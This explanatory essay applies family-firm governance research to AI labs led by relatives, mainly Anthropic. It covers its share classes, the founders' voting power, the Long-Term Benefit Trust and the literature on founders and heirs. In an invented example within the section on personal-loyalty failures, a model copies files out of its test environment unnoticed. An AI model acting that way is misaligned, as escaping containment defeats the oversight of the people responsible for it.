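# What family-firm governance research predicts for AI labs led by relatives

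## Family firms, and the AI labs that relatives lead

A family firm is a company in which people related by blood or marriage hold enough ownership, votes or top posts to steer it. Families control 54% of the world's listed companies, according to *What is a Family Firm and Why Does It Matter?* by Bennedsen, Lu and Mehrotra (2025), and they dominate among private companies almost everywhere. At Hermès, the French luxury house, for example, more than 70 relatives own about 70% of the shares, a family trust protects their control, and the chief executive is a sixth-generation descendant of the founder.

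Economists and management scholars have studied family firms for decades, mostly to find out whether having relatives in charge makes a company more or less profitable. A frontier AI lab builds the most capable AI systems, and a kin-led lab is one with relatives among its founders or most senior officers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a brother as chief executive and his sister as president. It listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026) and has publicly committed itself to developing AI responsibly. Research on family firms can help answer whether a family tie at the top makes that sort of commitment stronger or weaker.

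### Three tests that pick out different companies

Researchers mostly use three tests to distinguish family firms from other firms. A firm meets the ownership test if relatives hold more than a certain fraction of its shares. It meets the voting-control test if they can win a shareholder vote, which they may manage with few shares if those shares have extra votes. It meets the management test if they fill the top posts.

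Hermès passes all three tests, but Suzuki, the Japanese carmaker, does not. Bennedsen and colleagues report that its founding family has owned less than 1% of the shares on average for more than 70 years. Yet until recently, the top job kept going to men who had married the family's daughters and become its adopted sons. At Microsoft, by contrast, Bill Gates was the largest individual shareholder and, through the 1990s, the chief executive, so any test based on a founder's stake counts the company under him as a family firm. None of his children worked there, and he never planned for one to take over.

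Microsoft in those years was a lone-founder firm, run by its founder without help from relatives. An heir-run firm, such as Hermès, has passed to a later generation. Anthropic falls between these two types because a founder works there alongside a sibling or spouse.

Scholars have never agreed on how to combine the tests. Bennedsen and colleagues counted 29 different yes-or-no definitions in 122 papers. Ownership alone is enough in 47% of the definitions they surveyed, and management alone is enough in 15%. The ownership threshold ranges from a single share to more than half of the shares. Only 8% of the definitions require the family to intend to pass the business on.

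The share of companies that count as family firms depends heavily on the definition. Belén Villalonga and Raphael Amit studied the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, between 1994 and 2000. With a 5% ownership test, 37% of their sample are family firms. Also requiring succession within the family lowers the figure to 19%, and further requiring several relatives in the business lowers it to 7%. Among all Danish limited companies, more than 95% are majority-owned by one person or family. Adding tests for management, a second relative and a second generation reduces the share to well under 25%.

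The definition of a family firm also affects the results. Several American studies found that large family firms outperformed other firms. In 2007, Danny Miller, Isabelle Le Breton-Miller and two co-authors re-examined the evidence and found that the advantage disappeared once they excluded companies still run by their founders. In *Looking Back at and Forward From Family Governance and Firm Performance* (2018), Miller and Le Breton-Miller added that performance also depended on whether any relatives were present with the founder. Bennedsen, Lu and Mehrotra explain in *What is a family firm and why does it matter*, a short piece for the European Corporate Governance Institute, that family firms in Villalonga and Amit's sample outperform only under the broadest definition. They underperform once the definition requires succession and several relatives.

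Research on innovation has the same problem. One team found that family firms spend less on research and development, and another that they get more out of what they spend. A third found in 2022 that family firms led by their founders were less innovative than non-family firms, while those led by newly installed heirs were more innovative. *Examining the “Family Effect” on Firm Performance* (2018) attributes the ambiguous findings on performance partly to this mixing of unlike samples, since some researchers simply asked respondents whether theirs was a family firm. *Reflections on the F PEC Scale of Family Influence* (2018), which discusses a scale for measuring the degree of family influence, rejects comparisons between family and non-family firms as unwise. That seems too strong, given how much researchers have learned about founders from such comparisons. But a claim that family firms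 do better or worse is nearly useless for judging any one company unless one knows how the study defined a family firm.

### Anthropic under the three tests

Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in January 2021, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. Dario is chief executive and a director. Daniela is president and chairs the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, joined the technical staff in January 2025. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, reported that he works on safety planning, including the responsible scaling policy, Anthropic's published rules linking its models' capabilities to the safeguards it must have. His manager was Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, rather than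 his wife or brother-in-law. Karnofsky had earlier been Dario's roommate, and he and Daniela lived with Dario while they were engaged.

Anthropic fails the usual ownership test for a family firm. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, calculated from the filing that each co-founder holds about 1.4% of the company. Including a small number of options and stock units that belong to Karnofsky, the siblings together hold just under 3%, which is below a 5% threshold. Even so, each sibling's holding was worth about $14.2 billion at the price investors paid in the spring of 2026, and each has pledged to give away 80% of it.

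Anthropic also fails the voting-control test for a family firm, though less clearly. One special share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and it belongs to a company that all seven co-founders own together. If most of them cannot agree, the share follows the public shareholders' vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The two siblings among the co-founders therefore need support from others to decide how the share votes.

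Anthropic clearly meets the management criterion. Its chief executive and president are siblings, and they held two of the seven board seats according to The Information's organisation chart, last updated in May 2026.

So Anthropic is a family firm only because relatives hold its top posts. That meets the definition at the start of this section, but only about 15% of the definitions in the survey treat management as sufficient. Most published results therefore come from samples that would probably have excluded a company like this. Anthropic also does not meet Robert Donnelley's 1964 definition, which requires close identification with at least two generations of a family. The closest match in the literature is the founder-run firm with relatives present, but researchers have often included such firms in a larger group.

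### Relatives at other labs

Elon Musk holds more than 80% of the votes at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, so a study that counts a founder's stake would classify SpaceX as a family firm but not Anthropic. Yet in its 2026 *S-1/A*, an amended registration statement, SpaceX declared that no family relationships exist among its directors and executive officers. The declaration covers those nine people but not xAI's researchers, so an in-law on the technical staff, as Karnofsky is at Anthropic, would not appear in it.

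Elon Musk's brother, Kimbal, sits on the board of Musk's carmaker, Tesla. Critics have complained that Tesla's directors are too close to the chief executive, according to The Standard's *SpaceX IPO filing shows Elon Musk can retain board control*. Supervising a relative from the board is different from working as an executive under that relative. Kimbal Musk does only the first, while Daniela Amodei does both, as chair of her brother's board and as his president.

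G42, an AI group in Abu Dhabi, is a borderline case. Its chairman is a brother of the president of the United Arab Emirates, so a ruling family helps steer it. But the relative who matters most holds office in the state rather than in the company. The worry at G42 would be that the government's wishes override safety commitments, and a rule about which executives may supervise their relatives would do little to prevent that. Whether G42 counts as a frontier lab is also debatable.

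As of early December 2026, Anthropic is the clearest known example of an AI lab led by relatives, but the evidence does not show that it is the only one. SpaceX's declaration does not cover OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral or the Chinese labs, and each of them would need a similar check. Even if every company declared that its executive officers had no family ties, there could still be ties below that level.

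### Safety missions and personal loyalty

A safety mission is a lab's stated commitment to limit harm from its AI systems, even if doing so reduces revenue or slows development. Anthropic's mission has a legal form because the company is a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of those it affects. Its charter gives that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". According to Mathews and Goldman, the founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it was becoming too commercial and neglecting safety research.

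How well the commitment would hold under pressure is disputed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) finds that the company is downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This makes it harder to judge how relatives affect a lab's decisions. If a lab drops a costly safeguard, the ordinary explanation is that it wanted the money or feared a rival, and family feeling may have played no part.

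A personal-loyalty failure is a decision that goes against the safety mission because the person making it protects or defers to someone close to them. It can take three forms. The examples that follow are invented.

The first is shielding a relative. A chief executive learns that his cousin, who runs model testing, approved a release when the tests of whether the model could help someone make biological weapons were only half finished. If anyone else had done this, he would have taken them off the job and paused the release. Instead, he calls it a paperwork error, has the tests completed quietly, and leaves his cousin in charge of testing the next model.

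Deferring to a relative looks more innocent. For example, a lab's president might believe that a training run should stop until a new safeguard works, while her brother, the chief executive, wants to continue because a competitor is weeks from launching. She would take the matter to the board if she had a different boss, but she lets it go because she has trusted her brother's judgment since childhood and doesn't want the quarrel to continue at home.

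The last form is discounting a warning about a relative. An engineer tells the chief executive that the head of security, who is the chief executive's wife, has ignored signs of a model copying files out of its test environment. He knows she is careful, so he assumes the report comes from office rivalry, and nobody checks the logs.

In each case, the fault is that the same person would have decided differently given the same facts about a stranger. Outsiders can almost never observe what that other decision would have been. The three forms also occur outside families, since old friends shield and defer to one another too, and Anthropic's other co-founders have worked with the Amodeis for years. Any added effect of kinship has to be measured against the effect of such long relationships, and it may sometimes be a benefit. A sister may be the one colleague who can tell a chief executive that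 he is wrong without fearing for her job.

In *To grow or to harvest?*, the management scholars Le Breton‐Miller and Miller (2008) offer a milder version of the same idea. They suggest that divided loyalties to the business and the family may help explain how family firms differ from lone-founder firms. They add that the outcome also depends on how much the owners control, which posts they hold and how many relatives and generations take part.

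### How far the analogy reaches

The most obvious difficulty is that the studies usually measure profit and market value, and a safety mission is a promise to give up some of both when necessary. A finding that founders raise a company's value is not direct evidence of whether they would delay a dangerous product. It could even be evidence that they would not, if the founders who create the most value are also the most reluctant to slow down.

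Anthropic also differs from the firms in much of the literature, where families hold large stakes and the firms have often lasted for generations. A family that owns 70% of a luxury goods company bears most of the loss when the company does badly. The Amodeis own about 3% of Anthropic, and most of the people harmed by a badly handled AI system would not be its shareholders. Anthropic is also less than six years old and still led by its founders, so results about heirs do not yet apply to it.

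Anthropic is the only clear case of a lab led by relatives, so nobody can compare such labs with the rest, or separate the effect of a sibling at the top from everything else unusual about the company, such as its legal form or the trust that elects most of its board. Even an average over hundreds of companies would be of limited help, because the fear about AI concerns a rare and very bad decision, which matters far more to a safety mission than the average result. Bennedsen and colleagues mention that family firms tend to have extreme results, good and bad, which is one reason the averages conflict.

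The research on how relatives behave toward one another carries over best to AI labs. If siblings in a furniture business are slow to dismiss each other, or quicker to share bad news, the cause is presumably that they are siblings, so the same should be true in an AI lab, though the strength of the effect there is unknown. Estimates of how much more family firms earn carry over less well, because they depend on the size of the family's stake, the industry and the researcher's definition of a family firm.

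## How many votes two siblings hold at Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei own just under 3% of Anthropic, but they need only two allies to decide most questions that go to its shareholders. Anthropic gives votes to some shares that have no claim on profits, and withholds votes from others that do. The siblings have less power over the board, because a separate body elects most of the directors, and more over daily decisions, which need no vote.

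### Five classes of shares

Ordinary investors buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each and a claim on profits. Class N shares, held mostly by business partners, carry the same claim but no votes except where the law requires them. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus of November 2026 that Amazon owns 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, all without a vote on general matters.

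The other three classes carry votes but no claim on profits. The single Class F share carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which covers shareholder proposals and the election of some directors. The co-founders own it through a company called the Founder LLC. The single Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and use the share to elect and remove a majority of the board. Class E shares go to employees other than the co-founders and carry votes only on what Anthropic's registration statement calls "certain limited matters". Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, would qualify for them because he is an employee but not a co-founder.

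Selling more Class A shares does not reduce the Founder LLC's 50.1% of the vote. If the LLC supports a proposal and every Class A shareholder opposes it, the proposal passes by 50.1 to 49.9. Lichtenberg points out that a co-founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the LLC votes.

Nearly all the siblings' voting power comes through the LLC, not their own Class A shares. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's charitable fund together hold about a third of the company in Class N shares, so the siblings' stake comes to roughly 4% of the Class A votes, or about 2% of the general shareholder vote.

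### Who elects the seven directors

The Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the general shareholder vote elects the other three. The Founder LLC has a majority of that vote, so it can fill all three seats. Dario and Daniela hold two of those seats. The third was still open in September 2026, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters story about a draft of the filing.

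Before the listing, outside investors elected their own director. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board as it stood in early October. Common shareholders elected the siblings, and holders of preferred shares, a class for investors in the private company, elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust had chosen Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat was vacant. After the listing, the Trust kept the same number of seats, but the founders gained control of the vote that fills the investors' seat.

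The Trust's share of the board has grown. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trustees would elect a gradually increasing number of directors. They have had the right to elect four since February 2026, but Zinner adds that one of those seats requires an additional approval. The Trust can therefore fill only three seats on its own, one short of a majority. If the approval had to come from the founders, they could prevent the Trust from electing a majority by withholding it.

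### The rule inside the Founder LLC

Besides the siblings, the LLC's first members are Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of the "continuing founders", those who are still members, decides how to vote the Class F share, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Each founder has an equal vote, so four of the seven can direct the share.

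Without a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 60% of the Class A votes favour a proposal, they contribute 29.94 percentage points of support (60% of 49.9), and the LLC adds 30.06 (60% of 50.1). The total is 60%, the same as if the Class F share did not exist.

If all seven founders vote yes or no, one side always has a majority, so this fallback applies only if someone abstains or the founders split among several candidates. It becomes more likely with six or four members, because they can tie.

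### How often the siblings' votes decide the result

A common measure of voting power, associated with the lawyer John Banzhaf, counts how often a voter could change the outcome. It assumes each founder is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. A founder is decisive if changing their vote would change whether a majority votes yes.

For any one founder, the other six can vote in 64 ways. The founder is decisive only when exactly three of those six vote yes, because a fourth yes creates a majority. Three people can be chosen from six in 20 ways, so the founder is decisive in 20 of 64 cases, or 31.25%.

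If the siblings always vote together, they decide whether a proposal passes when two or three of the other five founders vote yes. Those five can vote in 32 ways. Ten of these have two yes votes and ten have three, so the siblings are decisive in 20 of 32 cases, or 62.5%.

Each of the other founders becomes less powerful, casting the deciding vote in 25% of cases instead of 31.25%. The siblings vote yes or no together, and the remaining four founders can vote in 16 ways, which again gives 32 combinations. The founder is decisive if the siblings vote yes with exactly one of the four, or if the siblings vote no and exactly three of the four vote yes. Each happens in four ways, for a total of eight combinations out of 32.

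The same method gives the figures for a smaller LLC, provided both siblings are still members.

| Founders remaining | Votes needed | Each founder, if all vote independently | The siblings, voting as one | Each other founder, if the siblings vote as one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 4 | 31.25% | 62.5% | 25% |
| 6 | 4 | 31.25% | 62.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 3 | 37.5% | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 3 | 37.5% | 75% | 25% |
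| 3 | 2 | 50% | 100% | 0% |

The siblings' joint figure is always twice that of one independent founder, so by this measure they gain nothing in total by combining their votes. But they do win more often: with seven founders, a pair that always votes together is on the winning side 81% of the time, compared with 66% for a founder when everyone votes independently.

The table understates the siblings' position when the number of founders is even, because it shows a tie only as a failure to reach a majority and omits what happens next. If four founders remain, the other two can tie with the siblings but cannot outvote them, and a tie passes the decision to the Class A shareholders.

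### If the siblings disagree

The LLC's rule treats the seven founders alike, so we can only assume that the siblings vote together. When they disagree, their votes cancel out and three of the other five founders can decide the outcome. If the siblings agreed half the time, as chance would produce, they would cast a decisive joint vote in 31.25% of cases. If they agreed nine times in ten, the figure would be about 56%.

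The assumption that everyone else votes at random is also unrealistic. The Reuters story describes the seven as a bloc that has stayed united for five years, and one person's vote rarely changes the result in a group that nearly always agrees. Any four of the other founders could also decide the result by voting together, however the siblings voted. The percentages therefore measure how the rule distributes power among people whose views are unknown, and they do not predict how often the Amodeis will get their way.

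The siblings' two votes matter most when the founders vote on one of them. Suppose some founders wanted to remove Daniela from the board because she had protected her brother from criticism over a safety lapse. If both siblings voted to keep her, they would need only two of the other five founders to join them, while her opponents would need four.

Having the siblings abstain would be of limited help, because the rule requires a majority of the continuing founders, which appears to mean four of seven even when two do not vote. If the other five split three to two against Daniela, there would be no majority, and the Class A shareholders would decide. That would at least take the decision away from her family and closest colleagues.

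### What happens as founders leave

According to Ya Libnan, a co-founder can lose their place in the LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". So a founder who resigned in protest over a safety decision would also give up their vote. If two founders other than the Amodeis left because they distrusted the siblings' judgment, the siblings' figure would rise from 62.5% to 75%, making it easier for the siblings to control the share.

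The Class F share lapses only after the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If only the Amodeis and one other founder remained, the siblings could outvote the third founder and direct the share for as long as that founder stayed. If the third founder left too, the siblings could apparently direct it alone for up to 90 more days. But four of the other five founders would have to leave before the siblings held this majority. If one sibling left first, the other would have one vote, like each remaining founder.

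Replacement members could change this. According to the Reuters story, the September draft counted "co-founders or their successors" toward the minimum of three, but Lichtenberg's account of the October filing mentions only founders. If successors count and also vote, the LLC could stay at seven members and the Class F share might never lapse. The siblings would then keep the share of power shown in the table's first row.

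The siblings' voting power would grow if a successor reliably voted with them. Three members of a seven-person LLC who always vote together decide the outcome in 14 of the 16 ways the other four could vote, because they need only one more vote for a majority. Replacing one of the siblings with an independent successor would end the family bloc. The founders' choice of successors could therefore matter more than the departures.

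Once the Class F share is gone, the Class A shareholders will fill the three seats that the founders now control, but they will not be able to replace those directors all at once. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, an arrangement companies have used to resist hostile takeovers. The Trust would keep its power to elect a majority of the board.

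### Overruling the Trust

The Trust's majority on the board is the main formal limit on the founders, so it matters who can overrule the Trust. In June, Fortune (2026) described a "kill switch" held by a supermajority of Anthropic's investors. But loops found nothing in the company's charter, as it stood in October, that let shareholders override the trustees. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes of shares. loops inferred that any power to dismantle the Trust must be in its founding agreement, which was not public.

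The arrangement changed with the listing. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees support them. The founders would presumably act through the Class F share and the employees through Class E. If so, people who work at Anthropic now have a power that Fortune had attributed to its investors.

The siblings' influence depends on the size of the majority that either group needs, which Mowshowitz does not give. If a simple majority of the seven founders is enough, the siblings need two allies to pass an override and two to block one. If five founders must agree, the siblings need three allies to pass an override but only one to block it.

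Employees are a less certain check than they may appear, because they work for the siblings. If the Trust's directors dismissed Dario for ignoring a safety rule, a vote to overrule the Trust could become a vote of confidence in a popular chief executive, and some staff might fear the consequences of opposing him. Others may have joined Anthropic for its safety mission and be quicker than the founders to side with the trustees. Nobody has tested the override yet.

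### Directors and executives

The Founder LLC controls shareholder votes, but each director has one vote on the board. The Trust's four directors can therefore outvote the siblings and the third director whom the LLC elects. If the four voted together, they could replace the chief executive even if every founder objected, unless someone overruled the Trust.

That majority depends on the Trust filling all its seats. Jay Kreps, one of the directors it had elected, resigned in May 2026, and the Trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Dario could therefore win an ordinary vote with only his sister and Razavi on his side. The conflict exception would presumably stop him from breaking a tie over his own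 dismissal, but it is less clear whether it would cover his sister's.

Accounts of the Trust's direct powers differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story in German, reports that the Trust can block important decisions. According to Popular AI, Anthropic's filing gives the trustees no authority over strategy or day-to-day management. Both could be true because, as loops reports, Anthropic must notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The notice gives the trustees time to act through the directors they elect.

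Most decisions that affect safety never come to a vote. Executives and their staff decide how to train a model, which tests to run and when to release it, while the board supervises them. If Dario approved a release before the tests were finished and Daniela chose not to object, neither would need votes from the Founder LLC. The directors, whose meetings Daniela leads as chair, could intervene only if they learned of the decision.

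## Conflicts between owners, managers and outsiders

Shareholders leave nearly all of a company's decisions to its managers, whose goals may differ from theirs. Economists call the resulting losses agency costs. The standard account, Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976), divides these costs into three parts: what the owners spend on watching the manager, what the manager spends on guarantees of good behaviour, and the loss that remains because the manager still does not decide exactly as the owners would.

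A manager who owns a whole company bears the full cost of any company money he spends for his own benefit. If he sells 5% of the shares, each dollar he spends this way costs him only 95 cents, and the new shareholders pay the rest. A manager who holds a fraction α of the shares will therefore keep spending until the last dollar is worth only α dollars to him. With half the shares, he will spend a dollar on something he values at 51 cents. The benefits Jensen and Meckling list go beyond office comforts to include charitable gifts, friendly relations with employees and buying supplies from friends, so a favour to a relative fits easily.

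Investors can protect themselves by paying less for shares, but this doesn't protect people who don't buy any. Suppose a company is worth $100 million under a sole owner, who sells 40% of it and then lets its value fall to $95 million. Buyers who foresee this will pay only $38 million, which is 40% of $95 million. The owner's remaining shares are worth $57 million, so he ends up with $95 million and bears the whole $5 million loss. That gives him a reason to accept supervision before he sells.

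Jensen and Meckling thought that managers' lost effort probably mattered more than their perks. A manager with a small stake in the company has less reason to take on difficult new ventures. At an AI lab, some of that lost effort might be welcome if it slowed a race between companies, but the neglected work could just as easily be safety testing.

### The case for and against family control

Family control is supposed to ease the conflict between owners and managers while worsening the one between controlling shareholders and everyone else. The argument, which Villalonga, Amit and colleagues (2014) review in *Governance of Family Firms*, goes as follows:

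1. Managers who own little of a company tend to serve themselves at the owners' expense. This is the owner–manager conflict.
2. Small shareholders do little to stop them, because each would bear the cost of watching and receive a sliver of the benefit.
3. A family with a large stake keeps much of that benefit, so it watches more closely. A bank or government with the same stake has weaker reasons, since its gains belong to its own shareholders or to taxpayers.
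4. If a relative runs the company, the owner and the manager are almost the same person, and there is less to watch.
5. Enough votes to discipline a manager are also enough to take benefits at other shareholders' expense, for example through a generous contract with another family business. This is the controller–minority conflict.
6. A family does not have to divide those benefits among thousands of owners, so it has more to gain from taking them.

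In this argument, the benefits come from owning a large stake and the danger comes from having the votes. Anthropic's founders have a majority of the general shareholder vote but own only about a tenth of the company, so on this theory they would bring most of the danger and little of the benefit.

The argument is weak where it treats a family as one person with one interest and assumes that the relative in charge is competent. A relative who owes the job to nepotism may waste more than a hired manager would have taken. The argument also leaves out attachment to the company, which may matter as much as money. In an earlier study that Villalonga and colleagues describe, firms owned by their founding families were worth 12% more than non-family firms in the same industry, compared with a premium of only 2% for firms owned by other individuals and families. If founders watch over a company partly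 because they care about it, they may keep doing so even when their stake is small.

### Founders and heirs in large American companies

Anderson and Reeb (2003), in *Founding-Family Ownership and Firm Performance*, found that family firms in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, performed better than the other firms in the index from 1992 to 1999. Founding families were present in about a third of the companies and held 18% of the shares. The relation between the size of the family's stake and performance was not linear. Anderson and Reeb had expected to find that families harmed other shareholders, but they found no sign that family ownership hurt minority shareholders.

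Their comparison did not separate a family's shares from its extra votes. Villalonga and Amit (2005) separated the two in *How do family ownership, control and management affect firm value?*, using their seven-year sample of 508 Fortune 500 companies. Under their broadest definition, a company is a family firm if a founder or relative serves as an officer or director, even without a large stake, so Anthropic would qualify.

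Villalonga and Amit measured value by Tobin's q, a company's market value divided by the total assets in its accounts. Family firms averaged 2.17 and other firms 1.95, but the gap between firms led by founders and those led by heirs was much larger. After adjusting for industry, size, growth and other factors, they found that having a family member as chief executive made no significant difference overall, because the effects of founders and heirs cancelled out.

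The next table shows average q by who was chief executive and whether arrangements such as shares with extra votes gave the family more votes than its stake would. Each observation is one company in one year.

| Chief executive | Family has extra votes | Observations | Average q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founder | No | 149 | 3.42 |
| Founder | Yes | 66 | 2.44 |
| Descendant of the founder | No | 122 | 1.72 |
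| Descendant of the founder | Yes | 194 | 1.75 |
| Non-family firms, and family firms with a hired chief executive and no extra votes | No | 2,015 | 1.97 |

Firms whose founders had no extra votes did best by a wide margin. Anthropic most resembles the firms in the second row, since a founder runs it and a special share gives the founders more voting power than their stake alone would. Firms in that row were still worth more than the comparison group, by 0.47 in the raw figures and 0.67 after adjusting for industry, but only the adjusted difference was statistically significant.

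Villalonga and Amit concluded that the conflict between owners and hired managers costs shareholders more than the conflict between a founder and minority shareholders, but that the ranking reverses when an heir is in charge. They also inferred that founders' extra votes reduce firm value. This inference is less certain because it rests on 66 observations, and the adjusted difference in value between founder firms with and without extra votes is significant only at the 10% level, the loosest conventional threshold.

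### Do founders cause success, or stay because of it?

A family may sell a company it expects to falter and keep one that is thriving. Family firms would then appear to perform better even if the families contributed nothing. Villalonga and Amit's data partly support this objection, since companies with a high value in one year were more likely to be founder-run in the next.

They tried to answer it with a two-step model, which estimates how likely a company is to be a family firm from its earlier value and company-specific share-price volatility, then adjusts the comparison for that likelihood. The adjustment increased the apparent effect of founders. For founders without extra votes, it rose from 1.09 to 3.91, which is hard to take literally because it is almost twice the average q of the whole sample. The method also assumes that earlier value affects present value only through the family's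 decision to stay. This seems unlikely, although they got similar results using volatility alone.

Comparing each company with itself over time is more convincing, because it removes any advantage that a company always had. The founder effect remains in this comparison but falls by about half, to 0.56. However, the sample contains only 21 changes between family and non-family status over the seven years. Neither method accounts for founders whose companies failed before they could reach the Fortune 500, so the results are better evidence about founders who have already succeeded, as Anthropic's have, than about founders in general. Researchers have something close to a natural experiment only for heirs, from Danish successions.

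Pooling studies from many countries makes the average effect of family involvement on financial performance look much smaller. O'Boyle, Pollack and Rutherford (2012) found essentially no relation, with a correlation of 0.006. Wagner, Block and colleagues (2015) gathered 380 studies and found a positive effect in 61% of them. The largest of these analyses, Hansen and Block's *Exploring the relation between family involvement and firms' financial performance* (2020), covered 1,095 studies from 61 countries and found a statistically significant but economically small positive effect. The effect was stronger in large and listed companies, and when performance was measured by accounting profits rather than market value.

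Pooling more studies does not settle cause and effect, since hundreds of comparisons can share the same flaw. The pooled results do make it hard to argue that relatives generally ruin companies or generally improve them. For Anthropic, the distinctions between founders and heirs, and between voting rights and ownership stakes, are more informative than the average.

### The gap between votes and stake

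In a 2002 study of 1,301 listed companies in eight East Asian economies, Stijn Claessens and three co-authors separated the effects of voting power and ownership stakes. Companies were worth more when their largest shareholder had a larger claim on profits, and worth less when that shareholder's share of the votes exceeded that claim. According to Villalonga and colleagues, the benefit of a larger claim came mainly from family owners. On the whole, the harm from excess votes did not cancel the benefit of concentrated ownership.

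The result fits Jensen and Meckling's argument. An owner with 30% of the votes pays 30 cents of every dollar they waste if they hold 30% of the shares, but only 5 cents if they hold 5%. But Villalonga and Amit note that another team found a different pattern in Sweden, where value fell with the family's claim on profits and not with its excess votes.

The gap at Anthropic can be estimated from figures Lichtenberg took from its filing. The company put 846.8 million shares into a charitable fund, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, and described them as 5% of its shares, counting options and similar claims. That implies a total of about 16.9 billion shares. Each co-founder holds about 240 million and has pledged to give away 80%.

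| Holders | Stake in the company | Stake after giving away 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One co-founder | 1.4% | 0.28% |
| Dario and Daniela Amodei | 2.8% | 0.57% |
| All seven co-founders | 10% | 2% |

These figures predate the listing. Judging by the proceeds Zinner reports and the $83 share price, Anthropic sold about 1.4 billion new shares in November 2026, which would reduce a founder's 1.4% stake to about 1.3%.

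The founders' 50.1% of the general vote exceeds their stake by about 40 percentage points, and the gap would be 48 points after the gifts. Founding families in the Fortune 500 held on average 18.8% of the votes and 15.3% of the shares, a gap of 3.5 points. Even in a 1985 study of American companies with two classes of shares, a structure designed to create such gaps, officers and their families typically held 57% of the votes and 24% of the shares. Anthropic's gap is so far outside the range of ordinary firms that multiplying it by a published coefficient would not give a reliable estimate.

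Investors have sometimes done well under such arrangements. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed in the United States since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. Perhaps founders with more control make better long-term decisions. Or perhaps only founders of very promising companies can persuade investors to accept fewer votes, in which case the unequal votes did not cause the higher returns.

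### What a small stake does to the founders' motives

If Anthropic paid a relative's company $100 million more than its services were worth, the siblings' shares would lose about $2.8 million in value, or $570,000 once they had given away 80% of them. They would lose the same amounts if Anthropic spent $100 million on a safeguard that brought in no revenue. With a small stake, they lose little by favouring either a relative or safety, so in theory it weakens both the profit motive and the discipline of ownership.

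Each Amodei sibling owns only a small percentage of Anthropic, but the fifth of those shares that each plans to keep was worth about $4.3 billion at the closing price on 20 November 2026. Most of their wealth is probably in Anthropic. *The Family Firm Profitability Premium* (Berzins, Bøhren and Stacescu, 2023) found that Norwegian family firms' return on assets was 1.4 percentage points higher than other firms'. The advantage was larger when the family owned more of the firm, had less money elsewhere, or had spread that money less widely. By that finding, the Amodeis' concentrated holdings would make them more attentive to profit, while their small percentage and great wealth would make them less so.

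Promising money to charity can give a founder a new reason to want a high share price, such as funding malaria research or AI safety. That reason may also be easier to defend in an argument about whether to delay a product. Founders can also give shares away and keep the votes. Dario has already moved 4.6 million shares into charitable funds, and Lichtenberg reports that he still votes them.

Anthropic's financial commitments also push its executives to pursue profit. Zinner puts these commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months of September 2026. Executives would need enormous revenue to meet them even if none of them owned a share. No supplier or competitor puts similar pressure on executives to refuse a cousin an over-generous contract or to move a relative out of the wrong job. The executives' small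 stakes therefore probably weaken the restraint on favours more than they weaken the pursuit of profit.

### Tesla buys the cousins' company

In 2016, Tesla agreed to buy SolarCity, a solar panel installer, for about $2.6 billion in Tesla stock. Elon Musk was Tesla's chief executive and chairman, and also SolarCity's chairman and largest shareholder. His cousins Lyndon and Peter Rive had founded SolarCity and ran it. The company was running short of cash.

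Musk owned about 22% of each company, so if Tesla had overpaid for SolarCity, he would have lost roughly as much on his Tesla shares as he gained on his SolarCity shares. Most other Tesla shareholders would only have lost money. The case is relevant to kinship because the family tie and Musk's reputation gave him reasons to rescue SolarCity even if he made no money from it.

Two of Tesla's seven directors, Musk and Antonio Gracias, also sat on SolarCity's board and recused themselves from the vote on the deal. Musk's brother Kimbal, also a director, did not recuse himself, although he too was a cousin of the Rives and owned SolarCity shares. The board never set up a committee of independent directors to negotiate, but it did make the purchase conditional on approval by shareholders without a conflict of interest, who cast about 85% of their votes in favour.

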